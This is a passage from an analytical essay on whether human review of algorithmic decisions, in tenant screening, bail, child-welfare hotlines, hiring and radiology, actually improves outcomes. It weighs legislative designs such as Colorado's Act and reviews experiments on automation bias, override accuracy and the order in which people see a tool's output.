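An agency would begin by justifying the tool in writing. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency could largely automate a decision if it needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is not trustworthy, people should decide without it. In the mixed cases, people decide by default, and the agency may add the algorithm only if research shows that it improves their decisions.

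The agency would also have to show that its proposed oversight works. Green suggests laboratory experiments with ordinary people to find problems cheaply, followed by experiments with the staff who will use the tool. After adoption, the agency would keep monitoring, for instance by checking whether staff override the tool more often for one racial group than another. None of the policies Green surveyed required this kind of test before use.

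Finally, the agency would publish its case and could not use the tool until the public or an elected body had approved it. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule that city departments need the city council's approval to use surveillance technology. Federal agencies could invite public comments, as they do for new regulations.

Green's plan suits the problem because it makes the organisation prove what a human-involvement exemption assumes. It is also slow, and delay harms people if the tool would have been fairer than the officials it assists. The plan covers only governments. A city council can vote on a benefits algorithm but could hardly vote on every landlord's screening report, so in the private sector a regulator would probably have to review evidence from the companies that sell the tools.

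### Lighter duties for every influential tool

Another option is to cover every tool that influences an important decision but keep the duties light. Colorado's 2026 Act is the main example, and it also requires developers to document their tools, as FPF, a privacy think tank, notes. Under such a law, the agent's diligence matters less, because misjudging it does relatively little harm to the applicant or the landlord.

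EPIC supports Colorado's broad definitions but wants much heavier duties. Its proposed notice would include the weight the tool gives to different characteristics, details of the training data, and procedures for continued testing. A small landlord could not write such a notice without the screening company's help, and few renters would finish reading it. Critics who defend wide coverage by arguing that it costs little should be wary of adding these requirements.

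Industry objects partly on principle. SIFMA, a securities industry trade association, asks for a standard of meaningful human involvement in its *Letter to Colorado AG on ADMT Rulemaking* (2026). CCIA wanted a presumption that general-purpose AI tools fall outside the Act when a person keeps full authority over the decision.

Firms may also stop employing people to review cases if doing so brings them no legal benefit. Crootof and colleagues give examples of organisations keeping people out for legal reasons. YouTube, for instance, is said to automate copyright removals partly because a human reviewer might be expected to carry out a more complicated and expensive legal analysis. In that example, adding a person creates an extra legal burden. A law that treats assisted and automated decisions alike creates no such burden, but some firms would probably still automate to save reviewers' wages.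 A legislature could respond by reducing a few duties when a person is properly involved, as Colorado's older privacy rules do, while keeping notice for everyone.

### An exemption that firms have to earn

A legislature could also keep the exemption but make it conditional on results. Wagner proposed an early version in which organisations should benefit from having a person in the loop only if that person has a meaningful decision to make. Wagner would judge this by the person's time, qualifications, support, access to information and authority, and by whether they regularly disagree with the system. Heavy personal liability would be a warning sign, because it suggests that the person is there to take the blame. Wagner hoped that, to qualify, firms would give staff more time and training.

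Most of these are conditions for good work, and a firm could satisfy them on paper. A stricter version would use Green's burden of proof and test whether staff actually correct errors. For example, a landlord might give agents 200 old applications with their scores, 20 of them wrong because a tester has altered the data, perhaps by recording a dropped eviction case as a lost one. The original court record would still be in the file, so an attentive agent could find the error.

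Suppose the agents correct 12 of the 20 wrong scores but also overrule 9 of the 180 correct ones. The total number of errors falls only from 20 to 17, because 8 of the planted mistakes remain and the agents have added 9 of their own. A regulator would therefore need to compare total errors with and without the agents, separately for different groups of applicants.

Such a test would have weaknesses. Agents who know they are being tested will read more carefully than they do on a busy day, so the landlord would have to slip test files into ordinary work. Planted errors also have to be visible in the file, so a good result would be weak evidence of how agents handle relevant facts that the file omits. A landlord with a dozen flats could not run the test. The screening company could run one for many clients, but it would not know how much time each client gives its agents.

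Even in a firm that passed the test, the agents would make some mistakes, and the people affected would still want to know what was in their files. It would make more sense to exempt these firms from expensive duties, such as offering an opt-out, than from giving notice. But a conditional exemption would attract firms only if the duties it lifted cost more than testing their staff. Where the duties are mainly a link on an application form and a letter after a rejection, as in Colorado, most firms would find it cheaper to comply.

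## Do people catch wrong outputs when the inputs are in front of them?

A person who can see an algorithm's inputs and overrule its output will probably correct some of its mistakes. They will also sometimes overturn correct outputs, so the number of mistakes they catch doesn't show whether they improved the decisions.

To work that out, let *e* be the share of the tool's outputs that are wrong, *c* the share of those wrong outputs that people correct, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they overturn. Overrides, meaning human decisions that depart from the tool's output, reduce the total number of errors when:

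*e* · *c* > (1 − *e*) · *f*

The left side gives the corrections and the right side gives the new errors. Suppose the letting agents correct 40% of a screening tool's errors and overturn only 3% of its correct outputs. The table shows what happens to 1,000 applications as the tool improves.

| Tool's error rate | Errors with the tool alone | Errors the agents correct | New errors the agents make | Errors after overrides |
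|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 27 | 87 |
| 7% | 70 | 28 | 28 | 70 |
| 4% | 40 | 16 | 29 | 53 |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | 30 | 36 |

Agents with the same skill improve results when the tool errs 10% of the time and worsen them when it errs 4% of the time, because a better tool leaves fewer errors to catch and more correct outputs to overturn. They break even at an error rate of *f*/(*c* + *f*), about 7% in this example. To break even with the more accurate tool, they would have to catch 72% of its errors or overturn fewer than 1.7% of its correct outputs.

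Total errors still fall from 87 to 36 as the tool improves, but with the best tool the agents would have caused 30 of the 36. A landlord who compared one year with the next might still credit the agents with the drop.

To solve this, the agents have to get better at choosing which outputs to override. Telling them to trust the tool more doesn't solve it, because if they override both right and wrong outputs half as often, *c* and *f* both halve and the break-even point stays at 7%.

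The condition treats all errors as equally bad, and a legislature might disagree. If wrongly rejecting a good tenant is twice as bad as accepting one who stops paying, then correcting 16 wrongful rejections slightly outweighs making 29 mistaken acceptances. Someone also has to establish which outputs were wrong. People can use court records to establish that an eviction case belongs to somebody else, but nobody learns whether a rejected applicant would have paid the rent. Researchers have dealt with this problem in different ways, which makes their results harder to compare.

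### Mistakes that a careful reader could find

The most encouraging evidence comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline workers decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that uses public records about the family to predict the risk to the children, and scores each report from 1 to 20. A technical fault made some database queries return zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the workers saw. They studied 11,802 reports from 2015 to 2017, excluding those the county was legally required to investigate.

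The workers paid attention to the tool. Before they had it, they investigated 58% of the reports it would have placed in the highest-risk group, and afterwards 71%. But they also often noticed when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and about 30% of the others. The visits that followed suggest the workers chose well. The county later provided services in more than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the other investigated cases in that range.

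The workers were less good at catching scores that were too high. The tool flagged the highest-risk reports for mandatory investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to overrule the flag. Workers overruled 43% of the flags that the fault had caused, compared with 34% of all flags. These figures are not quite *c* and *f*, because the score covers only one reason to investigate and a worker could be right to overrule an accurate flag. Still, the gap is small, and below the highest range of scores the workers hardly distinguished overestimates from correct scores. This kind of error matters more to a rejected tenant, because a score that overstates their risk can lose them the flat.

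The tool displayed a score but none of its inputs, so the workers did not see the two side by side. They found the correct records in a separate county database, and they had also heard the call. De-Arteaga and colleagues think that the records, the call and the workers' experience of doing the job before the tool existed all helped, but they were unsure whether displaying the inputs would have helped too. Workers might have spotted the zeros, or they might have trusted the summary and stopped opening the original records.

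The Allegheny study is therefore better evidence for giving people access to original records than for showing them a tool's inputs. A letting agent who has only the screening company's file can't check it against the original records.

In earlier experiments, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018, *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*) recruited 3,800 people online to estimate the prices of flats in one New York neighbourhood. In the main comparisons, everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat and the same price prediction from a statistical model, all on one screen. Some also saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for every bathroom. The researchers then invented a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced.

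The flat's odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was plain from the inputs, but people who saw the model's prediction still gave higher estimates than people who worked without it. The researchers suspect the prediction anchored them. People who also saw the formula did worse still, probably because the extra numbers distracted them from the flat itself. In the last experiment, a short warning about the combination improved people's estimates, and those who saw the formula no longer did detectably worse.

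On ordinary flats, people who saw the model's predictions made smaller errors than people who didn't, but larger errors than the model alone. On a real one-bedroom flat with two bathrooms, which the model also overpriced, people who saw its prediction made smaller errors than the model, but people who hadn't seen it made the smallest errors. An organisation that compared its staff only with the tool would conclude that human oversight had worked and miss that the tool had made the staff's estimates worse.

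The participants were laypeople earning a dollar or two for estimating prices, so they had much less reason to be careful than someone deciding about a person's home. The experiments are still a useful test of whether people oversee a tool better when they know how it works. The FDA encourages developers of clinical software to explain its logic and to flag unusual patient data, and these results support the flags more than the explanations. A screening company could add a similar flag, such as "the landlord dropped this case," next to the score.

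### Bias that a single case does not reveal

Seeing the inputs helps less when nothing in an individual file looks wrong. Wilson, Sim and colleagues tested this with hiring in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). Their 528 participants had four minutes to read a job description, five résumés and an AI's recommendations, and to choose three candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, two were equally qualified Black, Hispanic or Asian men, and the fifth was unqualified for the job.

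Participants showed no significant racial preference when they had no recommendations or balanced ones. But for high-status jobs, they favoured the white candidates about 90% of the time when the AI recommended only white candidates, and about 9% of the time when it recommended only the other candidates. When the AI had a milder bias, matching the rates at which real language models had preferred white candidates, participants reproduced that bias almost exactly.

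The experiment tested whether reading the résumés protects candidates from a biased tool, and it protected them very little. It didn't measure how well people catch factual errors, because the four candidates were equally qualified and choosing the recommended ones was not a mistake in any single case. The discrimination was in the pattern across many choices, which a participant who made only four sets of them could hardly see.

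Even participants who thought the recommendations were poor sometimes shifted toward them. Wilson said in a press release, quoted by the trade publication HR Dive, that people went along with the bias unless it was obvious. That fits the results for the most extreme recommendations, which participants did not quite follow in full.

Professional recruiters might do better than online participants, although participants who reported hiring experience did no better in this study. Participants also had little time, and in 15% of rounds they chose the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. The researchers excluded these rounds, so the published results come from the people who were paying more attention.

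In the European Commission's Joint Research Centre study *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) had human-resources and banking professionals from Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with an AI's advice. Some received advice from a discriminatory AI and others from one programmed to be fair. According to the Commission, the 1,411 professionals were equally likely to follow either AI's advice.

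This result weakens the case for overrides. If people reject wrong and correct outputs equally often, *c* equals *f*, and the condition holds only for a tool that is wrong more than half the time. The experiment gives no sign that the professionals could tell good advice from bad, though it doesn't prove that *c* equals *f*, because it compared whole systems rather than individual outputs.

The Commission's researchers have described the result in two ways. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that the professionals largely ignored the AI's advice. EU Policy Lab (2025) emphasised that they followed fair and unfair advice alike, and warned that human oversight might perpetuate discrimination. Both can be true, because people can follow two kinds of advice equally rarely. The difference matters for policy because, if professionals mostly ignore a tool, their own prejudices are a bigger threat to applicants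 than the tool's bias. The 2025 account also reports that the fair AI reduced gender bias without eliminating it, so the advice had some effect.

### Bail judges who depart from risk scores

American bail judges provide some of the best evidence on decisions made with an algorithm's output and inputs side by side, because many of them receive risk scores and researchers can measure the consequences of their overrides. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) covers 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. For each defendant, the judge received a report with a recommendation to release or detain, two risk scores and all the inputs behind the scores. The report also contained information the algorithm did not use, such as details of the charges, whether the defendant was homeless, and notes from a court officer. Judges usually decided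 from this report before the hearing began, and could override the recommendation for any reason.

Judges overruled the algorithm in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants it would have released, and released 54% of those it would have detained.

To judge these overrides, Angelova and colleagues had to estimate how detained defendants would have behaved if released. The court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the researchers could base this estimate on how defendants behaved under judges who released nearly everyone. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that lenient judges did not look worse merely for releasing more people.

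On average, the judges' overrides increased missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. The algorithm would have done better than 90% of the judges and worse than the other 10%. Nearly 70% of the judges could have improved on their overrides by flipping a coin.

The stronger and weaker judges had similar years of experience, overrode the algorithm about equally often, and used its inputs in much the same way. The difference seems to lie in how they used other evidence. The weaker judges gave too much weight to details that predict little, such as an address in another state. They also became more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that someone else on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent crime. In a survey, the stronger judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker ones gave more to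 demographic factors such as race.

This complicates the argument that a person should be free to ignore the tool because they may have information it lacks. All the judges had outside evidence in the same report, and most used it badly. Angelova and colleagues cite a similar finding by Hoffman, Kahn and Li that managers who more often overrode a hiring tool ended up with worse employees.

Results from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, were more favourable to human judgment. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data from 1,891 cases in which the judge was randomly assigned to see a risk assessment or not. The judge chose between requiring cash bail and releasing the defendant on a signature. Seeing the recommendation increased the judge's agreement with it from about 70% to 76% of cases, but didn't detectably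 change how often the judge's decisions were wrong.

Following the recommendations alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's, mainly by imposing cash bail on people who would have caused no trouble. The algorithm recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge, working without the recommendations, imposed it in about 25%. This probably explains much of the apparent conflict with the mid-Atlantic study, since an algorithm can rank defendants well by risk and still recommend detaining too many of them. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the recommendations as they stood, including their harsh cutoff. Angelova and colleagues adjusted the cutoff to match each judge, so they tested only the ranking.

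The Wisconsin trial also shows why it is risky to treat an override as a caught mistake. When the tool recommended cash bail, the judge chose a signature bond instead in 48% of cases where the judge had seen the recommendation and 57% of cases where the judge had not. Most of the disagreement would therefore have happened anyway, because the judge was more lenient than the tool. The judge need not have noticed anything wrong with its output.

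The recommendation may also influence a judge in a way that the score does not. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In borderline cases, a recommendation to be lenient made lenient decisions 30–40% more common. Albright suggests that the recommendation changed the consequences a judge could face for a decision, presumably because a release that goes wrong is easier to defend if an algorithm recommended leniency. A landlord who wanted an agent's own judgment might therefore show the agent the 52 without the word "reject".

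De-Arteaga and colleagues mention earlier research in which people who had to account for their decisions showed less automation bias. Elections are an extreme form of accountability, but they seem to have had the opposite effect on bail judges. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Pretrial misconduct hardly changed, so the judges had deferred more without getting better at choosing when to defer. They soon returned to their usual habits.

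In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the wider research and conclude that AI tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. They also find large gaps in research on how judges respond to advice and how their responses vary between judges and courts. The 10% of judges who beat the algorithm are an encouraging exception, but nobody has shown how to train the rest to match them.

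### Counting the same fact twice

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that separated the value of seeing an AI's output from the value of outside evidence. In it, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The radiologists always saw the X-ray, which was the AI's only input. The clinical history was therefore outside evidence, and an assessment with the X-ray and the AI's predictions was a side-by-side decision.

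The standard for accuracy was the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists. When radiologists saw the clinical history, their assessments came 4% closer to this standard on average. When they saw the AI's predictions, their assessments did not improve on average, even though the AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. They did take the predictions into account, since the average gap between their assessments and the AI's predictions shrank by 18%. The predictions made their assessments more accurate when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, and less accurate when it was unsure.

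Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people should combine two pieces of evidence. It uses odds, where 2 to 1 means that something is twice as likely to be true as false:

log(final odds) = *b* · log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* · log(the person's own odds)

The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which it should multiply the person's odds. An ideal reasoner sets *b* and *d* to 1 and counts only what the AI adds to the evidence they already have. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight, so their *b* was below 1. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same X-ray.

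The second mistake is easy to make with a tenant score. A letting agent might read the file, notice the short credit history, and put the odds of missed rent at 2 to 1. For someone who knew nothing else, a score of 52 might triple the odds. But the score is low largely because of the same credit history, so it should perhaps raise this agent's odds by only a fifth, to 2.4 to 1, or a 71% chance of missed rent. An agent who treats the score as entirely new evidence triples the odds to 6 to 1, or 86%.

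An agent who made both of the radiologists' mistakes, with a *b* of one half, would reach odds of about 3.5 to 1, or 78%. This agent gives the tool less weight than it would deserve as independent evidence, but still ends up too sure that the applicant will not pay. Telling the agent to be more sceptical of the tool would help a little, but would not fix the underlying mistake of counting the credit history twice.

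This is a particular problem for rules such as Colorado's, under which an agent's review of the tool's own inputs may help a landlord show that the score did not materially influence the decision. A credit report may seem to the agent to confirm the score, but it adds little new evidence if the tool has already used it.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Correctly combining its predictions with each radiologist's judgment would have raised that figure to 86%. Because the radiologists did not combine them well, Agarwal and colleagues found it better to give most cases to either a radiologist alone or the AI alone. This conclusion would change if training could correct the two mistakes. It also depends on judging accuracy by agreement with the specialists, who could be wrong about a patient, though the main results held under several other standards.

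### Why the findings differ

Outside evidence explains part of the difference between these studies. Clinical history helped the radiologists, and the Allegheny workers could use the phone call and the county's original records. The bail judges show that outside evidence can also mislead, so its value depends on its relevance and on whether the person knows how much weight to give it. A letting agent would probably find a previous landlord's account of how the applicant paid rent useful, but probably not an impression of the applicant's manner at a viewing.

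Expertise matters too, but experience alone is a poor measure of it. The Allegheny workers had learned to interpret the records before they had a score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues wondered whether people hired later would do as well. But years of experience did not distinguish the best bail judges from the rest. The radiologists received instructions on how their tool worked, saw 50 examples of its output and had to pass a comprehension test, yet using it did not improve their assessments on average. They would probably have met California's requirement that a reviewer know how to interpret and use the output.

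Time pressure can make oversight worse. Earlier research that De-Arteaga and colleagues review linked it, along with complex tasks, to greater reliance on tools, and the four-minute limit in the hiring experiment may have contributed to its striking results. But more time is not enough by itself. The radiologists had no explicit time limit and spent just under three minutes on each patient. Seeing the AI's predictions slowed them by about 4% but did not help them on average.

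Whether people catch a wrong output may depend most on whether the mistake is visible. De-Arteaga and colleagues distinguish diagnosis, where a person could in principle establish the truth, from predictions about how people will behave, where some uncertainty always remains. An agent can find that a record belongs to someone else by checking its source, but can't check in the same way whether a tenant with a short credit history will pay next year's rent. People in these studies did best when a score conflicted with facts they could look up, and worst when they had to second-guess a forecast or notice a bias spread across many cases.

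This suggests that the override condition should apply separately to different kinds of error. An agent might correct most mistakes caused by wrong records but make the forecasts worse. A landlord could then let the agent correct the records and recalculate the score, but require a specific reason, such as a reference from a previous landlord, for overriding a score based on correct records. That would limit the agent's freedom to ignore the output, and the exemption treats that freedom as a safeguard.

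### What newer tools may change

None of these experiments tested people working with the language models that organisations can buy in late 2026. The radiologists used a model published in 2019, and the bail tools calculated scores from a short list of facts about the defendant. Wilson and colleagues based their milder bias on models from 2024 or earlier. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that a language model replacing the judge would have made more mistakes, but that finding dates from 2024 and is weak evidence about what a current model would do.

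Better models will probably make fewer errors, so people will have to be more selective about overruling them to do any good. These models can also use evidence that older tools ignored. If the screening company's next tool adds the letters from the applicant's previous landlords to its inputs, the score should improve, but the agent will have less to contribute and will be more likely to count the same facts twice.

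Current models can also give written reasons for a score. In the experiments with New York flats, extra detail about the model made it harder for people to notice its mistakes, while a short warning that a flat was unusual helped people correct them. A language model could write either kind of text. If it wrote three fluent paragraphs on why the applicant is a risk, the agent might not open the file, whereas one sentence noting that the eviction case never reached a judgment would direct the agent to the relevant page.

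## Does it matter whether the person judges before, with or after the output?

The letting agent may see the score of 52 on opening the file, only after typing in a view, or as a finished rejection with a button marked "approve". The file, the score and the agent's authority could be the same each time. Experiments suggest that the order changes what people decide, though usually not by much. An order that helps people reject bad advice also tends to make them reject more good advice.

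It therefore helps to distinguish how often people agree with the tool, how often they catch its errors, and how accurate their final decisions are.

### Anchors, commitments and defaults

Anchoring is the main worry about showing the output early. Researchers often measure a number's pull by how far people move toward it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (tool's estimate − first estimate)

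Suppose the agent would have rated the applicant 70 after reading the file, but sees the algorithm's 52 and settles on 61. The agent has moved half the distance to the algorithm's score, so the weight of advice is 0.5. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found an average weight of 0.51 in a pathology task, and a stronger pull under time pressure. At 0.51, the applicant would still just clear the landlord's cutoff of 60. At 0.6, the agent would settle on 59 and the applicant would lose the flat.

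Giving the tool's number a weight of one-half is sensible if the person and the tool are about equally accurate and rely on different evidence. It is a mistake when the number should get less weight, for instance because the tool used the wrong person's records.

A person who records a view before seeing the tool's output may anchor on that view instead of on the output. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) reviews research on why people find it hard to reverse a decision. People look for evidence that supports their decision, dislike wasting the effort they have put in, and feel more regret when they reverse it, even if the reversal improves the result. Reopening a finished case also takes effort.

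Defaults matter when the tool presents a finished decision for approval, because approving it takes one click and changing it takes more work and may require an explanation. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) describes RisCanvi, a system that rates the risk that Catalan prisoners will reoffend. Officials can confirm or modify its rating, but a second person has to validate any modification. Officials disagree with the rating only 3.2% of the time. That figure doesn't show how much the procedure contributes, since they may agree for other reasons. In an experiment reported in *Bias in the Loop* (2025), 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions. When they had to correct each error they flagged, they engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions.

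### People who judge first follow the tool less

Fogliato and colleagues tested whether the order matters by asking 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 kinds of abnormality in X-rays of 40 dogs. Eleven made side-by-side decisions, seeing each X-ray together with the AI's findings. The other eight recorded their diagnoses, then saw the AI's findings and could revise.

The side-by-side radiologists agreed with the AI on 91% of findings, and the human-first radiologists on 89%. The gap was wider when the AI flagged an abnormality: 71% of the time the side-by-side radiologists reported it too, compared with 65% for the human-first radiologists. Accuracy hardly differed, at 91% and 90%, and the AI alone scored 94%. (These scores are less impressive than they look. Only 7% of the possible abnormalities were present, so a radiologist who reported nothing at all would have scored 93%.)

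To see how well the radiologists caught errors, Fogliato and colleagues looked at the abnormalities that experts usually agree about:

| | Side-by-side accuracy | Human-first accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| When the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |

If these figures held generally, having people judge before they see the AI's output would make decisions more accurate only if the AI was wrong more than a third of the time, and nobody should use a tool that inaccurate. But the experiment was too small to measure such differences reliably.

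When an abnormality was critical for the animal, it made little difference whether radiologists judged before seeing the AI's flags or with the flags in view. Both groups reported about two-thirds of the critical abnormalities that the AI flagged. For less serious ones, the side-by-side group reported 76% and the human-first group 65%. Radiologists may have taken more care over the critical ones. An agent with a stack of rental applications may not see a rejection as critical, even if the renter does, and so may take less care over it.

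Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found a much larger effect on errors. In an online experiment, they showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI made suggestions, which were wrong for a quarter of the meals because it did not recognise the main source of carbohydrates. People could look for that ingredient in the photograph themselves.

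Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation straight away. Others had to record an answer first, wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, or click a button to see it. These three "cognitive forcing" designs are meant to make people think before they rely on the AI.

When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its suggestion straight away picked the ingredient it had wrongly named 64% of the time and the correct one only 8% of the time. With the forcing designs, these figures were 48% and 27%. People with no AI were right about the same meals 49% of the time, so the forcing designs recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy.

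Across all meals, however, the two groups identified the right ingredient about equally often, 56% of the time with immediate suggestions and 57% with forcing. Judging from the averages, people using the forcing designs did somewhat worse when the AI was right, at roughly 67% compared with 72%. They caught more errors but apparently turned down more good advice, which is the trade-off in the override condition. The experiment also doesn't show that the recorded answer in particular helped, because the three forcing designs did not differ significantly. Making people wait 30 seconds may work just as well.

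### When judging first improves accuracy

The best results for human-first decisions come from Green and Chen, in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. In March 2019 they asked 1,156 people online to predict whether defendants would miss court or be rearrested before trial, and 732 to predict whether borrowers would default. Each person judged 40 real past cases from short profiles, which contained everything a statistical model had used for its own prediction.

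Green and Chen scored each prediction as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², so that 1 is perfect. Someone who puts the risk of default at 30% for a borrower who then repays the loan scores 0.91. The average scores were:

| Who made the prediction | Defendants | Borrowers |
|---|---|---|
| People without the model | 0.750 | 0.757 |
| People who saw the profile and the model's prediction together | 0.774 | 0.802 |
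| People who judged first, before seeing the model's prediction | 0.772 | 0.799 |
| The same people, after seeing it | 0.782 | 0.813 |
| The model alone | 0.803 | 0.823 |

Human-first decisions were the most accurate of those made with the model's help, but only slightly more accurate than side-by-side decisions. In both settings, the difference was about as large as the gain from making the model 1% better.

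The middle row shows, surprisingly, that people who judged first did almost as well before seeing the model's prediction as other people did with it on the screen. They had seen its predictions for earlier cases, and Green and Chen think they had learned from them. A landlord might get some of this benefit by training agents on old files. But this learning also makes a first judgment less independent than it looks. An agent who has seen 500 tenant scores may have adopted the tool's way of scoring short credit histories, including any mistakes in it, and may apply it before seeing the next score.

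People who saw the model's predictions about defendants alongside the profiles relied on it less when it was more accurate. Having people judge before they saw the prediction removed this pattern, but did not lead them to rely more on the better predictions. Across the arrangements, people who matched the model more often were also more accurate, as one would expect with a model that outperforms them.

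The order also affected racial bias. Participants tended to predict a higher risk than the model for Black defendants and a lower risk for white ones. The gap was 2.3 percentage points in side-by-side decisions and 0.6 points in human-first decisions. This result is encouraging, but the participants were laypeople, so it is worth testing on professionals who make such decisions.

By contrast, a study of doctors found some evidence in favour of using the AI from the start. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases with a customised version of the language model GPT-4. Doctors who could use the AI from the start scored 85% on average. Those who recorded their own answers first scored 75% before consulting it and 82% afterwards. The difference between 85% and 82% could easily be chance, but doctors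 who used the AI from the start did 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps, a statistically significant difference.

GPT-4's output was probably more useful early on because it suggested possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, which could remind a doctor of something to consider. A tenant score is only a number, so it can only raise or lower the agent's estimate.

Everett and colleagues did not separate the cases in which the AI was wrong, so their trial provides little evidence about how well doctors catch its errors. Among doctors who judged first, scores on the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12. The AI's advice therefore sometimes did harm, though newer models would probably do less.

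### A good first judgment may not survive

A person who judges first still has to decide what to do when the tool disagrees. In a study by Agudo and colleagues, 150 people in Spain judged from witness statements how likely defendants were to be guilty. An invented AI system also rated each defendant, and its rating contradicted the statements in one case out of three. Half the participants recorded their own judgment before they saw the AI's rating, then confirmed or modified that rating. The other half confirmed or modified the rating first, then recorded their own judgment.

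In the case where the AI was wrong, 66% of the people who judged first recorded the right answer, compared with 37% of those who had already seen its rating. But after the people who judged first saw the rating and confirmed or modified it, only 43% gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34% among people who confirmed or modified it without judging first.

Only 25 of the 150 people accepted the AI's rating. Another 67 chose "medium" probability of guilt, although the statements pointed clearly one way. They had noticed that something was wrong and compromised. An auditor who counted only agreement with the tool would have missed its influence on these 67 people.

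In a second experiment, Agudo and colleagues gave 260 people nine cases with clearer evidence. The AI was wrong in three of them, and in those three, people who judged first again made better unaided judgments. But when people had to confirm or modify the AI's ratings, 31% of those who had judged first got all three right, compared with 30% of those who had not.

The veterinary radiologists, by contrast, revised only 5% of the diagnoses the AI disagreed with after seeing its findings. Expertise may explain part of this difference, but so may the design of the screen. The radiologists returned to their own diagnoses and could change them, while the participants in Spain were shown the AI's rating to confirm or modify. A landlord who wants to protect the agent's first judgment should therefore ask whether the agent wants to change that judgment, rather than the tool's recommendation.

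One of Colorado's proposed standards treated a judgment recorded before the person saw the algorithm's output as evidence that they judged independently, but such a record is convincing only if the final decision matches it.

### Approving a finished answer

Green and Chen also showed some participants the profile with the model's prediction already filled in as their answer, which they could change. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from that of participants who saw the same information and filled in the answer themselves. The pre-filled answer may have had little influence, or the participants who filled in their own answers may already have been using the model's prediction as a starting point.

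Sele and Chugunova (2024), in *Putting a human in the loop*, compared letting people adjust a default recommendation with having no human check. In the study, 292 people, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American teenagers had ranked in a maths test. They chose whether to get recommendations from a statistical model or another person, knowing that the two were equally accurate. Some had to submit the recommendation unchanged. Others saw it filled in next to the student's profile and could adjust it.

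People who could adjust the algorithm's recommendation did so in 63% of their predictions, so they were not just approving what they saw. They moved the recommendation by about 7 percentile points on average, counting the ones they left unchanged. But their changes made the predictions slightly worse, raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 points. They were also a little less likely to adjust the recommendations with the largest errors, and changed them by less when they did.

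Sele and Chugunova conclude that people failed to act as an "emergency brake". That is a little harsh, because some students do much better than anyone would guess from their background, and the profile may have given no sign that a recommendation was badly wrong. The experiment is good evidence that permission to adjust a forecast does not make it more accurate. It does not show whether judging first would have helped, because no participant judged first.

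The experiments therefore cover different comparisons:

| Experiment | Person judges first | Person sees the case and output together | Person approves or changes a finished answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green and Chen | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fogliato and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Everett and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No |
| Agudo and colleagues | Yes, then confirms or modifies the AI's rating | No | Yes |
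| Sele and Chugunova | No | Only with the answer filled in | Yes |

Only Green and Chen compared an ordinary side-by-side decision with approval of a finished answer, and their participants were laypeople working online. Approving the answer still differed from after-the-fact review, because nobody had acted on it yet and no applicant had received a rejection or sent in new evidence. We can't tell from these experiments whether an agent with the score and the file does better than a colleague who reviews the rejection a week later.

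*More Isn't Always Better* (2026) notes that research on human-AI decisions has widely adopted a classic design in which people make a judgment, receive advice and then decide. The design is popular because researchers can measure reliance by comparing the two judgments. But participants have already committed to a view before they see the advice, so the results may understate how much people rely on a tool when they see its output from the start.

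#### Reading order in medical screening

Medical screening seems a good place to look for better evidence, because radiologists have used software in both orders for years. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of lung scans, distinguishes "second-reader" software, which the radiologist consults after reading the scan without it, from "concurrent" software, which marks the scan during a single reading. These correspond to human-first and side-by-side decisions.

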